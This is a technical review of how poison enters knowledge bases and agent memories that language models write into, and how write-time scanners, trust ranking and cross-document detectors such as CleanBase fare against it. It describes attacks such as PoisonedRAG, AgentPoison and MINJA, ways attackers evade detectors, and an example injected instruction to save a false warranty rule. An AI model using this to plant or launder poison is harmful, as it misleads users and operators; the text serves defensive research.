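# Defences against poisoning of knowledge bases that language models write into

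## How language models write into knowledge bases, and how poison gets in

A language model by itself answers from what it learned in training. Practical systems usually also give it a collection of text to search before it answers, such as a company's manuals, an internal wiki or an assistant's notes on earlier conversations. Here, *store* means any such collection.

Operators used to fill a knowledge base once, from existing documents, and leave it alone. Now a language model, called a *writer model* in this role, often writes part of it by summarising documents as they arrive, condensing several sources into one note, or recording facts from a conversation for later use. Its output tends to improve retrieval, but it also opens a route for *poisoning*, which means getting false or hostile content into the knowledge base so that it shapes later answers or actions. The writer model can turn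 an untidy web page with such content into clean prose, which is then used in later sessions as established knowledge.

*The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts defences by whether they act when the system writes to the store, when it reads from it, or just before a stored item affects a decision. Write-time defences handle a candidate text in one of three ways. *Scanning* inspects the text and flags it without changing it. *Sanitising* removes or rewrites the suspect parts and keeps the rest. *Halting* refuses the write or holds it for review.

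### How retrieval works

The usual arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An operator splits the documents into short passages, and an encoder, which is a small neural network, turns each passage into a vector. A vector is a long list of numbers, and passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. The operator stores the vectors in a database called the index. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens when a user asks a question. The system encodes the question in the same way, finds the *k* passages whose vectors are nearest to the question's vector (five is a common choice for *k*), and places them in the prompt next to the question. The model then writes its answer from both.

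The system scores each passage by how similar its vector is to the question's vector, often using the cosine of the angle between them. Many systems add a keyword search, and some re-sort the first results with a second model. *The Price of Safety* notes that retrieval ranks passages by similarity and never checks trust. None of these steps measures whether a passage is true or checks who wrote it.

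*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) formally derives two conditions that a poisoned text must meet. It must rank among the *k* nearest passages for the attacker's target question, and once in the prompt, it must lead the model to give the attacker's answer.

An invented case shows how a writer model can help with both. A manufacturer guarantees its coffee machines for two years. Its support assistant, looking for advice on descaling, reads a public forum post that gives a correct procedure and mentions in passing that the warranty runs for five years. The poster may have misremembered, or may have a broken three-year-old machine and have put the figure there on purpose. The writer model turns the post into a tidy note under the machine's name: descale every two months, use citric acid, warranty five years. Weeks later, a customer asks about a machine that failed in its third year.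 The note ranks near the top of the search results, and the assistant promises a free repair.

The note leaves out the forum and the username, and it loses the offhand tone. *Laundering* is when rewriting a text removes the signs that it came from an untrusted source.

### Enriching documents before indexing

Users and documents often have different words for the same thing, and similarity search suffers for it. *Enrichment* adds model-written text to a document before indexing, in order to close that gap. Chen, Wolfson and colleagues (2025), in *EnrichIndex*, ran GPT-4o-mini once over every document in a collection, before any query arrived, and had it write three kinds of text:

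- a paragraph on the document's purpose, in lay terms;
- a paragraph of summary, also in lay terms;
- at most 20 distinct question-answer pairs.

One page can therefore yield up to 22 generated texts: one purpose, one summary and 20 pairs. The original and each of the three kinds get an index of their own, and the score of a document *o* for a query *q* is a weighted sum:

S(q, o) = α₁·S(q, original) + α₂·S(q, purpose) + α₃·S(q, summary) + α₄·S(q, question-answer pairs)

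The weights α were tuned on a held-out fifth of the data. In one example, a user wants the last traded value of a stock, which is in a database table whose column names are all trade jargon. A standard retriever ranked that table 36th, and enrichment raised it to second. Across five test collections and four underlying retrieval models, enrichment raised the share of relevant documents among the first ten results by an average of 4.75 points.

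The prompts allow the model to reject a text, by outputting None, only if it judges the text not "semantically meaningful". The forum post is meaningful, so it passes, and no step compares it with the manufacturer's own terms.

Enrichment may also help the post's content rank higher in search results. The post is mostly about descaling, so a question about warranties might never have retrieved it. A generated pair with the question "How long does the warranty last?" and the answer "five years" matches what the customer will type nearly word for word. Because the prompt encourages wording that differs from the source, an operator who later searches the store for the post's phrases will miss some of the entries generated from it.

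In EnrichIndex, the generated texts only affect the ranking. The retriever returns the original document, so the answering model would still read the forum post in its original offhand tone. If a system instead places the summary or the question-answer pair in the prompt, the answering model gets only the rewritten version.

### Distilling retrieved evidence into new documents

In *WRITEBACK-RAG*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) go further and have the writer model compose new documents. They argue that the facts needed to answer a question are often scattered over several pages, each full of other material. The method starts with training questions whose answers are known, and scores the model's answers against them. The score is s(none) when the model answers without retrieval, s(all) when it has the five retrieved documents, and s(d) when it has only a single document *d*.

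1. **Utility gate.** The method keeps a training question only if s(all) − s(none) > 0.01 and s(all) > 0.1. Retrieval must have improved the answer, and the improved answer must be at least partly right.
2. **Document gate.** The model answers again with one document at a time. A document stays if s(d) − s(none) > 0.01. If no document passes, the two that ranked highest stay anyway.
3. **Fusion.** The writer model picks up to eight evidence sentences from the surviving documents and merges them into one compact passage in an encyclopaedic style. It does not receive the known answer. The finished passages average between 72 and 93 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), depending on the test set.
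4. **Write-back.** The new passages go into a separate index. At question time the retriever searches both indices and merges the results into a single list of five.

Lu and colleagues tried this with four RAG methods, six test sets of Wikipedia questions and two language models. It improved all 48 combinations, by 2.14 points on average. The gain was largest on FEVER, a fact-checking set, at 4.79 points, and smallest on zsRE, a slot-filling set, at 0.56.

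Its gates are quality control, though an operator might mistake them for a security check. They test whether a document helps the model produce a known answer, but not where the document came from or whether its other statements are true. Suppose one training question is how often to descale the coffee machine, and the known answer is "every two months". If the model answers correctly only when it has the forum post, the post passes both gates with full marks, even though the scoring does not check the warranty figure.

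The fusion step gives some protection, since it selects sentences relevant to the question and may leave out the warranty remark. But the rewriting prompt makes the remark more likely to be kept, because it instructs the model to include names, dates and numbers that will help later searches, provided the evidence supports them. Here the evidence supports the five-year figure.

A worked example in *WRITEBACK-RAG* shows that errors can get into a passage without an attacker. The question is which liquid cadmium chloride is slightly soluble in, and the known answer is alcohol. All five retrieved documents passed the document gate, including one about a 1950s US Army operation that dispersed zinc cadmium sulfide over the country. The finished passage describes cadmium chloride and then states that "it" forms colourless, odourless crystals soluble in water or ethanol, but in the evidence that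 sentence comes from a document on a different compound, cadmium tetrafluoroborate. The passage still meets the method's own standard because it yields the right answer to the training question.

The document gate filtered very little on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. For 96.2% of the selected questions no document passed, so the top two went into the fusion by default. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that invented details may enter the store and be retrieved later, and that the method only adds text and has no step for deleting entries or resolving contradictions. Because the new passages are kept in a separate index, an operator can inspect them and roll them back once someone notices a problem.

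A related design, *Bidirectional RAG* (2025), stores the model's own answers after validating them, so that a good explanation given to one user can be reused for later users.

### Saving memories

An *agent* is a language model that uses tools and carries out tasks over many steps. Its working context is limited, so it keeps a long-term memory. In the design of *MemFactory* (2026), an extractor pulls facts, experiences and insights out of the raw history. An updater then compares each candidate with the existing entries and chooses one of four operations: add, delete, update or none. Delete and update matter for poisoning because they can remove correct information. For example, an updater that treats the five-year warranty as newer information could overwrite a correct entry, leaving no record of the disagreement in the store.

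Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four channels by which an agent comes to save something:

- An explicit instruction in the input names the content, and the agent stores it as given.
- A standing rule in the system prompt, for instance to save anything relevant, leaves the choice to the model.
- The context fills up or the session ends, and the agent compacts its history into a summary that it keeps.
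- The agent finishes a task and turns the steps it took into a reusable procedure.

Only the explicit instruction is a direct write. In the other three channels, the model infers what is worth keeping and can store an entry nobody asked for. The warranty figure could get in through compaction just because it was in the context when the session closed. Dash and colleagues found that agent systems typically store what the model decides to write without validating it first.

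Compaction can also turn a tentative claim into an apparent fact, even when the summariser is authorised (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*). For example, "I think it was five years" can become "Warranty: five years".

Unlike the other two routes, memory can carry poison from old entries into new ones. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe a cycle in which the agent retrieves memories, does a task and writes a record of the task back. If a poisoned memory influences the task, the new record may also contain the poison, and deleting the original entry then no longer removes it. The researchers tested five open-source memory systems, built variously on extracted facts, linked notes, graphs and layered stores, and all five were susceptible.

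### Prompt injection and false-fact poison

Poison comes in two forms that call for different defences. *Prompt injection* is text in a document that someone intends the model to follow as an instruction. *False-fact poison* states something untrue and contains no instruction.

The forum post is false-fact poison. It would be prompt injection if it also contained a sentence telling the assistant to save a new warranty rule and apply it to every customer. A scanner can look for such a sentence because it is a command, is addressed to a machine, and is out of place in a post about descaling. But the bare claim that the warranty runs for five years looks exactly like the true claim that it runs for two. Telling them apart takes an outside reference, such as the manufacturer's terms, or a reason to distrust the source.

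Dash and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between strong-signal attacks, which contain explicit linguistic markers, and weak-signal attacks, which have no detectable pattern. They conclude that defences designed for prompt injection do not cover weak-signal attacks.

The line between an instruction and a statement is not always sharp. Yang and colleagues describe an email that falsely says a user wants outgoing invoices sent to a certain address. In the email this is an instruction. Once the agent has stored it, it is a statement about the user's preferences, and a scanner that reads only stored memories would find no command.

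### Where a defence can act

A system can scan, sanitise or halt at any of three points between the forum post and the index. The information available to a defence differs at each point.

| Point | Material available | In the warranty case |
|---|---|---|
| Before the writer model reads the source | The original wording, and the channel it arrived by | A scanner reads the post itself. Sanitising could cut the stray warranty remark. Halting could bar forum posts from producing notes at all. |
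| After the note exists, before the system saves it | The rewritten note, plus the source if the system keeps the two together | A scanner reads clean prose. Sanitising could drop a line that the manufacturer's terms contradict. Halting could put the note in a queue for staff. |
| After enrichment, before indexing | Up to 22 further texts for each document | The pair on warranty length stands alone, which makes it easy to check. A halt has to cover every text derived from the post. |

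*Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes Aegis, an open-source memory layer that screens every memory in several stages before storing it. One stage looks for passwords, card numbers and personal data, and another looks for fixed phrases used in prompt injection. Any single stage can flag a memory on its own. An optional model-based classifier runs only on some writes, for instance when the content comes from an untrusted or unknown source or will be stored in a memory that several agents share.

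In *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), an enrichment agent rewrites approved edits as standard entries before they are scanned. A security check then looks for risky software dependencies, exposed secrets, unsafe code and personal data, and a collision checker searches the existing memories for similar questions and answers. The security check would not catch a wrong warranty period, but the collision checker might find an older entry that gives two years, if the store has one.

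### The early attacks

Three papers shaped later work. Zou and colleagues showed in 2024 that planting five texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468 made a RAG system give the attacker's answer to 97% of the chosen questions from the Natural Questions set. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, attacked agents by poisoning under 0.1% of the entries in a memory or knowledge base, but assumed the attacker could write to it directly. Their trigger phrases were fluent, which helped the attack get past filters based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, introduced MINJA, an attack that lets an ordinary user without direct access poison a shared memory just by sending queries. They found that 98.2% of its attempts to plant a record succeeded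 and 76.8% of its attacks had the intended effect.

Later tests suggest that those figures are near the top of the range. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated MINJA on a medical-records agent. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini. With six legitimate records already in place, two of them about the targeted patient, it succeeded 6.67% of the time. The test used a single pair of patients and small, older models, so the exact size of the drop means little, but the attack clearly works better when the memory is empty. Ordinary document handling can also weaken attacks. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that earlier poisoning methods become much less effective once a system splits documents into chunks and re-sorts the results. The same paper presents an attack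 built for such systems, which recovers the lost effectiveness.

### How to measure a defence

A scanner's *recall* is the share of bad texts that it flags, and its *false positive rate* is the share of good texts that it flags. Neither is enough to judge a scanner by itself, because bad texts are usually rare. If 20 of 10,000 candidate notes are poisoned, a scanner with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate catches 18 of them but also flags about 200 harmless notes. A reviewer would then find about one poisoned note in every twelve flagged.

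The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts after which the whole system gives the attacker's answer or takes the attacker's action. A poisoned text has to get into the store, come up in a search and then change what the model does, and papers differ in which of these steps they count. In *AgentPoison*, Chen and colleagues report that the poisoned entries came up in 82% of retrievals, while the attack worked from end to end in 63% of cases. Sunil and colleagues found a far wider gap when they ran MINJA against Llama-3.1-8B with legitimate records in memory, measuring 99.95% success at injection and 0% success for the attack.

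Yang and colleagues therefore report the stages separately. Their insertion rate is the share of runs in which the poison, or a recognisable part of it, is in memory after the write. Their retrieval rate is the share of later sessions in which it is retrieved. For behaviour, they count the runs in which the attacker achieves their aim in at least one later session. They exclude the session in which the agent first met the poison, because the poison can affect behaviour there without being stored in memory. The insertion rate tests a write-time defence most directly, and the later measures show whether poison that got past the defence did any harm.

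An attack's reported success rate also depends on how the study defines success. A simple method is to search each answer for the attacker's phrase, but this also counts answers that quote the false claim to reject it. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) used two methods to score the same saved answers, produced with and without TrustRAG, a defence that filters retrieved passages. On 100 questions with one poisoned passage each, phrase matching counted 60 successes both with and without the defence, which makes it look useless. When a language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim, it counted 35 successes without the defence and 11 with it.

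The total stayed at 60 because, by phrase matching, TrustRAG removed the attacker's phrase from 20 answers and introduced it into 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers and confirmed 16 of the removals. Of the 20 answers where the phrase newly appeared, 14 mentioned the false claim while doubting or rejecting it. In the other six, the model accepted the false claim only when TrustRAG was on.

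## Tests of scanners that inspect text before it is stored

Vendors built most text scanners to find prompt injection, so most published tests measure how many injections a scanner catches and how much harmless text it flags. *Utility Under Attack*, which Arulnidhi Karunanidhi published in August 2026, measures both for ten set-ups, then tests one of them on poison made up of plain false statements. Karunanidhi works at Quantify Labs, which builds Aegis, one of the systems in the comparison.

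### Ten set-ups and five sets of text

The Aegis pipeline has four stages. Stage 1 checks the length and encoding of a text and the structure of its metadata. Stage 2 is the secrets detector, which also looks for API keys (strings that give a program access to a service). Stage 3 applies the injection rules. Stage 4 is the optional language-model classifier, which rejects a text when its confidence is 0.8 or more. The first three stages run locally and take tens of microseconds, while the fourth needs a network call.

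Karunanidhi tested the first three stages alone, and all four stages with either GPT-4o-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 as the classifier. The other set-ups were a control with no protection, a short list of text patterns, each of the two language models alone as a judge, and three ready-made detectors: ProtectAI DeBERTa v2, LLM Guard and Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2. The first two detectors use DeBERTa, a small language model that developers often fine-tune to classify text.

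Two of the five test sets contain injections. The deepset collection mixes 263 direct injections, which a user types to a model, with 399 harmless prompts. InjecAgent supplied 250 indirect injections, which reach the model inside content it reads, such as a tool's output. These are closer to what a poisoned document would contain. The other three sets are harmless: 750 ordinary texts from the Dolly-15k collection, 750 synthetic memory entries, and the 339 sentences of NotInject. The NotInject sentences contain words typical of injections but use them innocently, to test whether a scanner blocks harmless text.

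| Scanner | Recall, direct injection | Recall, indirect injection | False positives, NotInject | False positives, Dolly | False positives, memory entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short pattern list | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| LLM Guard | 41.4% | 65.6% | 42.8% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
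| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 82.9% | 67.2% | 4.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Aegis, stages 1–3 | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Aegis, all stages, GPT-4o-mini | 67.7% | 74.4% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Aegis, all stages, Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0% |

One version of Aegis caught 83.2% of the indirect injections and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the NotInject sentences. Another caught 62.0% and wrongly flagged 1.5%. Both false positive rates are far below the DeBERTa detectors' 42.8%. The study's abstract reports the 83.2% recall alongside the 1.5% false positive rate, although these figures come from different versions.

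Claude Haiku 4.5 alone also did slightly better than the full pipeline that includes it, on both kinds of injection and without producing more false positives. The pipeline's advantage is therefore cost and speed, since it can run the cheap stages on every write and call the model for only a few.

Karunanidhi then switched the stages on one at a time to measure what each contributed. Before the language model was added, Aegis caught 155 of the 250 indirect injections, all through the secrets detector; the injection rules added none. Many of the InjecAgent texts try to extract data and contain strings shaped like credentials, which triggered the detector. An instruction to save a new warranty rule and apply it to every customer contains no such string, so it would probably reach the store unless the language model caught it. Adding the language model, Haiku, raised the total to 208 of 250.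 On direct injection, the injection rules raised recall from zero to 14.4%, the same as the short pattern list.

All these figures come from fixed texts that no attacker had tailored to the scanner. Karunanidhi built a harness for adaptive attacks but did not finish the planned tests, and treats the recall figures as upper bounds.

### Harmless text that scanners block

A false alarm does more harm when a system is writing to a store than when it is answering a single question. If the scanner rejects all the text it flags, that knowledge never enters the store, and nobody may notice. A security team that screened its notes with one of the DeBERTa detectors could lose about two in five of them if the notes resembled the sentences in NotInject.

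When injections are rare, even a modest false positive rate can make most of a scanner's flags wrong. Suppose a system handles 10,000 writes, 100 of which carry injections, and a scanner with 83.2% recall catches 83 of them. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the full pipeline's rate on the Dolly texts, the scanner also flags about 10 of the 9,900 harmless writes, so about nine out of ten flags are correct. At 3.9%, the DeBERTa detectors' rate on the same texts, it flags about 386 harmless writes, and only 18% of its flags are correct. That 18% assumes the same 83.2% recall, and with ProtectAI's actual recall of 66.0%, it drops to 15%.

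Aegis also blocked harmless text when Karunanidhi loaded it with ordinary chat histories. It refused 109 of 124,462 exchanges as suspected credential leaks because they discussed configuration files that contained password-like strings. None of the 109 mattered for the benchmark's questions.

A scanner can also have a low false positive rate because it rarely flags anything. *SkillGate* (2026) tested scanners on skill files, which are written instructions that a coding agent loads for a particular task. SkillGate's own scanner wrongly flagged 17 of 1,500 harmless files on average, or 1.13%. A rival wrongly flagged only 11, or 0.73%, but it also flagged only 27 malicious files. Two simpler scanners raised many more false alarms because they matched security vocabulary in harmless documentation. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) recommends checking whether flagged content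 behaves as suspected and whether the flagged operation serves the skill's stated purpose, since an operation such as logging in to a service is necessary in some skills but suspicious in others.

The same paper divides missed attacks into those the scanner never detected and those it detected but did not block, for instance because it graded the finding as minor. Karunanidhi's measure of recall counts every attack that is flagged, whether or not the write is blocked. According to Quantify Labs' *Aegis Memory*, the project's public description as of May 2026, the default settings rejected secrets but only flagged suspected injections, and left the language-model classifier off. An operator who kept those defaults would have had the 62.0% recall of the first three stages.

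*ElephantBroker* (2026), a memory system for agents, acts on a scanner's warnings before the writer model runs. If the scanner flags a tool's output, the system skips fact extraction for that output and logs the event. Its developers ran software tests but no task benchmarks, so the effect of wrongly skipped outputs on task performance is unknown.

A very small test can fail to reveal that a scanner blocks harmless text. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) describes a rule-based scanner from OWASP, a software security organisation. The scanner caught 37 of 40 attacks and raised no false alarms, but the test contained only 15 harmless samples. A scanner that wrongly flags 18% of harmless text would still flag none of 15 samples about one time in twenty. Two of the three missed attacks were access tokens slightly longer than the scanner's patterns expected, and the third was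 a data structure just under the size limit. The attacks covered injection, tampering with protected entries, leaked secrets and abnormal size, but not false statements.

### The poisoning test

To test false-fact poison, Karunanidhi used LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the evidence for each question is hidden in about 50 chat sessions. Aegis stored each exchange as one memory, about 250 for each question. It then retrieved the 15 highest-ranked memories for the question, and a language model had to answer from them or say that it could not.

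Karunanidhi gave Claude Haiku 4.5 each of 120 questions with its true answer, and the model wrote a plausible false answer and three short exchanges asserting it. In one case, the user has 20 Spotify playlists, but in the planted exchange the user asks how many there are and the assistant replies that there are 15. The exchanges reuse the wording of the question but contain no instruction or trigger phrase. Karunanidhi generated them in one pass and did not test them against the retriever or the scanner beforehand, so a determined attacker could probably do more damage.

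The 360 planted memories made up 1.2% of the store. Aegis refused none of them, and accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. A planted memory ranked first for every question, and all three planted memories came up each time, filling 20% of the retrieved text (three places in fifteen). The system usually retrieved the true evidence too. In a later run with the same poison and no ranking defence, it did so about 99% of the time, but accuracy was only 31.7%. The false memories did most of their damage by contradicting the true ones, which they seldom pushed out of the results.

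The count of zero covers only refusals. If the run used the defaults of May 2026, Aegis would have stored any memory that its injection rules flagged but did not refuse. Karunanidhi describes the poison as passing unflagged in a figure caption, but gives no separate count of flags. None of the rival scanners was tested on this poison.

### Whether falsity can be read from the text

Karunanidhi argues that a better scanner of the same kind would not have helped, because a text does not show whether it is false. The statement that a user has 15 playlists is true of some users and false of others, but a scanner that receives only the sentence has to give the same verdict for all of them. It must either block a true memory for some users or admit a false one for others. If each wording is as common among false statements as among true ones, the scanner's recall on the false statements equals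 its false positive rate on the true ones, which is no better than flagging at random.

This holds only if the scanner has no information beyond the text. A language model used as a scanner also has what it learned in training, so it could reject a note saying that water boils at 50 °C at sea level. That knowledge would rarely help it check a private fact, such as the number of someone's playlists or the warranty on a new machine.

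A classifier could also be trained to recognise how attackers tend to write, such as three exchanges that restate one figure in the words of a likely question. But it would detect the method of attack, so it would miss a customer who honestly misremembers a warranty and mentions it once. Checking fluency also helps little, because ordinary generated sentences have low perplexity.

Checking each new memory against those already in the store is more promising. Karunanidhi remarks that a scanner would need the correct answer to detect the poison, which would make the memory unnecessary. In this experiment, though, the store contained the true evidence, so such a check could have exposed the conflict. Quantify Labs lists a contradiction detector of this kind among the features of Aegis, but the study does not test it. The detector compares texts, so it does not refute the argument about single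 texts. It also cannot determine which of two conflicting memories is right. In LongMemEval, 78 of the 500 questions concern facts that changed over time, and a detector that blocked every contradiction would also block those genuine updates.

The argument therefore applies to any scanner that judges private or local facts one text at a time. The result of zero refusals in 360 is consistent with this argument, but it comes from one system and one way of generating poison.

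### Ranking by trust label

If a scanner cannot recognise a false memory, the system can still record which channel it came from and rank it lower. Aegis gives each memory a trust level when it is written, and the level depends only on the channel. The user's own conversation counts as internal, with a value of 0.7, and web pages and tool outputs count as untrusted, with a value of 0. The ranking score is a weighted sum of similarity, trust and some smaller terms. An untrusted memory therefore outranks an internal one when its advantage in similarity is greater than

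0.7 × (trust weight ÷ similarity weight).

This threshold is 0.175 with the weights that Aegis shipped, 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity. The planted memories, which were phrased like the questions, had an advantage of 0.32. Accuracy was 31.7% with the ranking defence and 30.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the threshold to 0.544. Accuracy recovered to 47.5%, and a planted memory ranked first for only 2% of questions.

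In that experiment only the poison was untrusted, so Karunanidhi built two further stores to see what the label does to honest content.

| Store | Accuracy with no trust weight | Accuracy with the higher trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| Poison, plus many harmless untrusted memories that no question needs | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| No poison, but all the evidence for the answers is untrusted | 85.8% | 4.2% |

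The 70.0% overstates how well the defence works, because the defence also removed a lot of irrelevant text from the results. In the store with untrusted evidence, the higher weight kept every piece of evidence out of the results for all 120 questions. The model mostly declined to answer, which is safer than giving a false answer but still leaves the user without the information. For example, an assistant whose only source on descaling is a public forum would lose that source.

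Karunanidhi concludes that no weight is both strong enough to stop poison and weak enough to admit honest untrusted evidence. Karunanidhi tested only two weights, so the claim about those in between rests on the formula and on how similar the benchmark's memories are to one another. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved text that may come from untrusted channels, but has not built such a limit. Any ranking of this kind also needs correct origin labels, and Louck, whom Karunanidhi cites, argues that an attacker can make untrusted text carry a trusted label.

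### Comparing documents across the store

A scanner can also compare documents with one another. PoisonedRAG plants five texts for each question, and because all five have to match the question, they also resemble each other. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this resemblance to search a whole store for poisoned texts before anyone queries it.

1. The method links each document to the ten whose vectors are most similar to its own.
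2. The method takes a random half of the links and computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of their similarities. It then keeps only links with a similarity above μ + 2.5σ.
3. It looks for cliques, which are groups of at least three documents that are all linked to one another, and removes every document in them.

Without the second step, CleanBase flagged more than 99% of the good documents in the two stores where Jin and colleagues tested this.

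They tested the full method on six stores and nine attacks, and compared it with two detectors that read one document at a time, DataSentinel and PromptGuard. PromptGuard is an earlier relative of the Meta detector in Karunanidhi's comparison. The table gives averages over the six stores. In the basic version of PoisonedRAG, each planted text contains the target question, while in the optimised version the attacker tunes each text to the retriever.

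| Detector | Good documents flagged | Basic PoisonedRAG texts missed | Optimised PoisonedRAG texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 27.9% | 35.6% | 44.8% |
| DataSentinel | 0.4% | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| CleanBase | 1.9% | 5.7% | 34.2% |

DataSentinel missed nearly all PoisonedRAG texts because it looks for instructions, and those texts often contain none. CleanBase does not rely on instructions, so it can catch false-fact poison if the attacker plants enough copies. On HotpotQA, a set of Wikipedia questions, it cut the success rate of the basic attack from 97% to 6%. On Natural Questions, it cut the success rate of the optimised attack only from 91% to 73%.

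Even a low false-positive rate can remove many documents from a large store. CleanBase wrongly flagged 1.8% of the 2.7 million good documents in the Natural Questions store, or about 48,000, and 4.0% of the 5.2 million in HotpotQA, or about 209,000. Jin and colleagues found that removing them hardly affected results on ordinary questions, because other documents contained the same knowledge. They also wrote questions about documents that at least one of the three detectors had wrongly flagged. For those questions, the share of relevant documents retrieved fell from 93.8% to 85.0% with CleanBase and to 10.3% with PromptGuard. PromptGuard had therefore probably flagged most of the sampled documents, and the loss is likely to be larger among those that CleanBase itself wrongly flagged.

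Wikipedia contains more repetition than many private stores, but a manufacturer's store may still have a warranty page for each of several similar coffee machines, differing only in model number. Those pages could easily form a clique, and CleanBase would then delete the warranty terms that contradict the forum post.

Jin and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the false positive rate, but their measured rates are better evidence. Let *p* be the probability that two documents not planted for the same question are similar enough to keep their link, *n* the number of documents, and *k* the number of neighbours. One term of the bound is the number of ways to choose *k* documents from *n*, multiplied by *p* to the power *k*. The paper's example uses a *p* just below 0.01. At 0.01, this term is far above 1 even for the smallest of the six stores, which has 5,183 documents, so the bound is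 above 100% and doesn't rule out any false positive rate. For a store as large as Natural Questions, *p* would have to be about one in a million for the bound to be useful. The proof also assumes that the similarities are independent, although documents on the same subject tend to resemble each other as a group.

Attackers who know about CleanBase can evade it, but their attacks then succeed less often. When a language model reworded the planted texts to make them less alike, CleanBase missed 20.3% of them on average. When the attacker knew the details of both the detector and the retriever, CleanBase missed 96.1%, and the attack succeeded 37.3% of the time, compared with 38.7% with no defence. Without the disguise, the same attack succeeded 48.8% of the time against an undefended system. CleanBase also cannot detect attacks that plant only two texts per question, because two texts can never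 form a clique. On a store of financial questions, using two texts instead of five lowered the basic attack's success rate from 42% to 29%.

Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase on six stores of Wikipedia articles, financial posts, arguments and scientific abstracts, but not on a store full of similar model-written text. Enrichment in the style of EnrichIndex can add 22 texts to one document, all on the same subject and in much the same style. A generated text's ten nearest neighbours might then all come from the same source document. If their links remain after the second step, CleanBase flags legitimate enrichment as an attack. If there are enough of these links to raise the average similarity, the cut-off rises too, and real poison may fall below it. An operator could avoid both problems by comparing only texts that derive from different sources, but that requires a reliable record of each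 text's source.

The security practitioner aminerj reported in *Document poisoning in RAG systems* that checking new documents for unusual clustering cut an attack's success rate from 95% to 20%. The store held only five legitimate documents. One reader objected that documents in real collections overlap heavily, citing an archive of interviews in which the same speaker makes the same point every time.

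Cisco's *Your Model's Memory Has Been Compromised* describes another scan of the whole store, which looks for documents that come up for an improbably large number of unrelated queries. It is suited to finding poisoned text meant to come up for all kinds of queries. It would miss a false warranty note that comes up only for questions about one machine.

### Looking for hidden text in files

Extracting text from a file can remove evidence of an attack. A PDF, for example, can contain words hidden from readers in white type or outside the visible area. Text extraction usually copies these words with the rest, and a scanner that runs afterwards cannot tell which ones were hidden.

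Thienpreecha and Subramanian (*CrackedPDFs*, 2026) generated 29,322 one-page PDFs to test detectors that inspect a file before its text is stored. A third of the PDFs contain a hidden instruction. The rest are harmless and include matched controls made from the same original pages as the PDFs with hidden instructions. These controls make it harder for a detector to succeed just by recognising that a program has altered the file.

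Thienpreecha and Subramanian's main detector combines features of the file, such as counts of white, tiny or off-page text, with the extracted words. They first removed the marker phrases that their own generator had inserted. On 2,919 test files, the detector caught 971 of 973 injections and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files, for an F1 score of 0.960 (F1 combines the share of injections caught with the share of flags that are correct). PromptGuard, which received only the extracted text, caught 25.2% of the injections.

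The detector had an overall false positive rate of 4.0%, but its false alarms were unevenly distributed. Its 95.9% accuracy on a balanced set of injected files and matched controls implies that nearly all of the false alarms fell on the controls, about 8% of which were wrongly flagged. The false positive rate could therefore be higher than 4.0% in a real collection with many unusual but harmless PDFs.

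Detectors that used only the structure of the file did poorly, with F1 scores of 0.502 and 0.651. A detector that used only the words scored perfectly, but it relied partly on marker phrases left over from the generator, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian discount its result. The combined detector may also owe much of its success to the wording of the hidden instructions, and a hidden false statement would not contain such wording.

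The detector also did poorly on unfamiliar methods of hiding text. One method spells out a message through the arrangement of letters. When Thienpreecha and Subramanian left it out of the training data, the detector ranked the injected file above its harmless partner in only 42.4% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. They did not test scanned documents, PDFs from real sources or attackers who adapt to the detector.

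## Measurements of document quality signals on model-written text

An operator whose scanner cannot tell false statements from true ones may try to keep poison out by admitting only well-written documents. A *quality signal* is a score that a system computes from a single document, such as a fluency score, a readability score or a classifier's rating, and uses to admit or rank it. Quality signals take little compute, and they catch older attacks that leave garbled wording. They are less promising for a store that a language model writes into, because attackers can also use language models, and the writer model turns reliable and unreliable sources alike into fluent prose.

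### Perplexity and AUROC

Perplexity is the usual choice. To compute it, a language model reads a text token by token and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of *T* tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log P(token *t* | earlier tokens) )

This is the same as multiplying the probabilities together, inverting the product and taking the *T*-th root. Suppose the scoring model is given "The warranty runs" and assigns the next three tokens, "for", "two" and "years", probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens.

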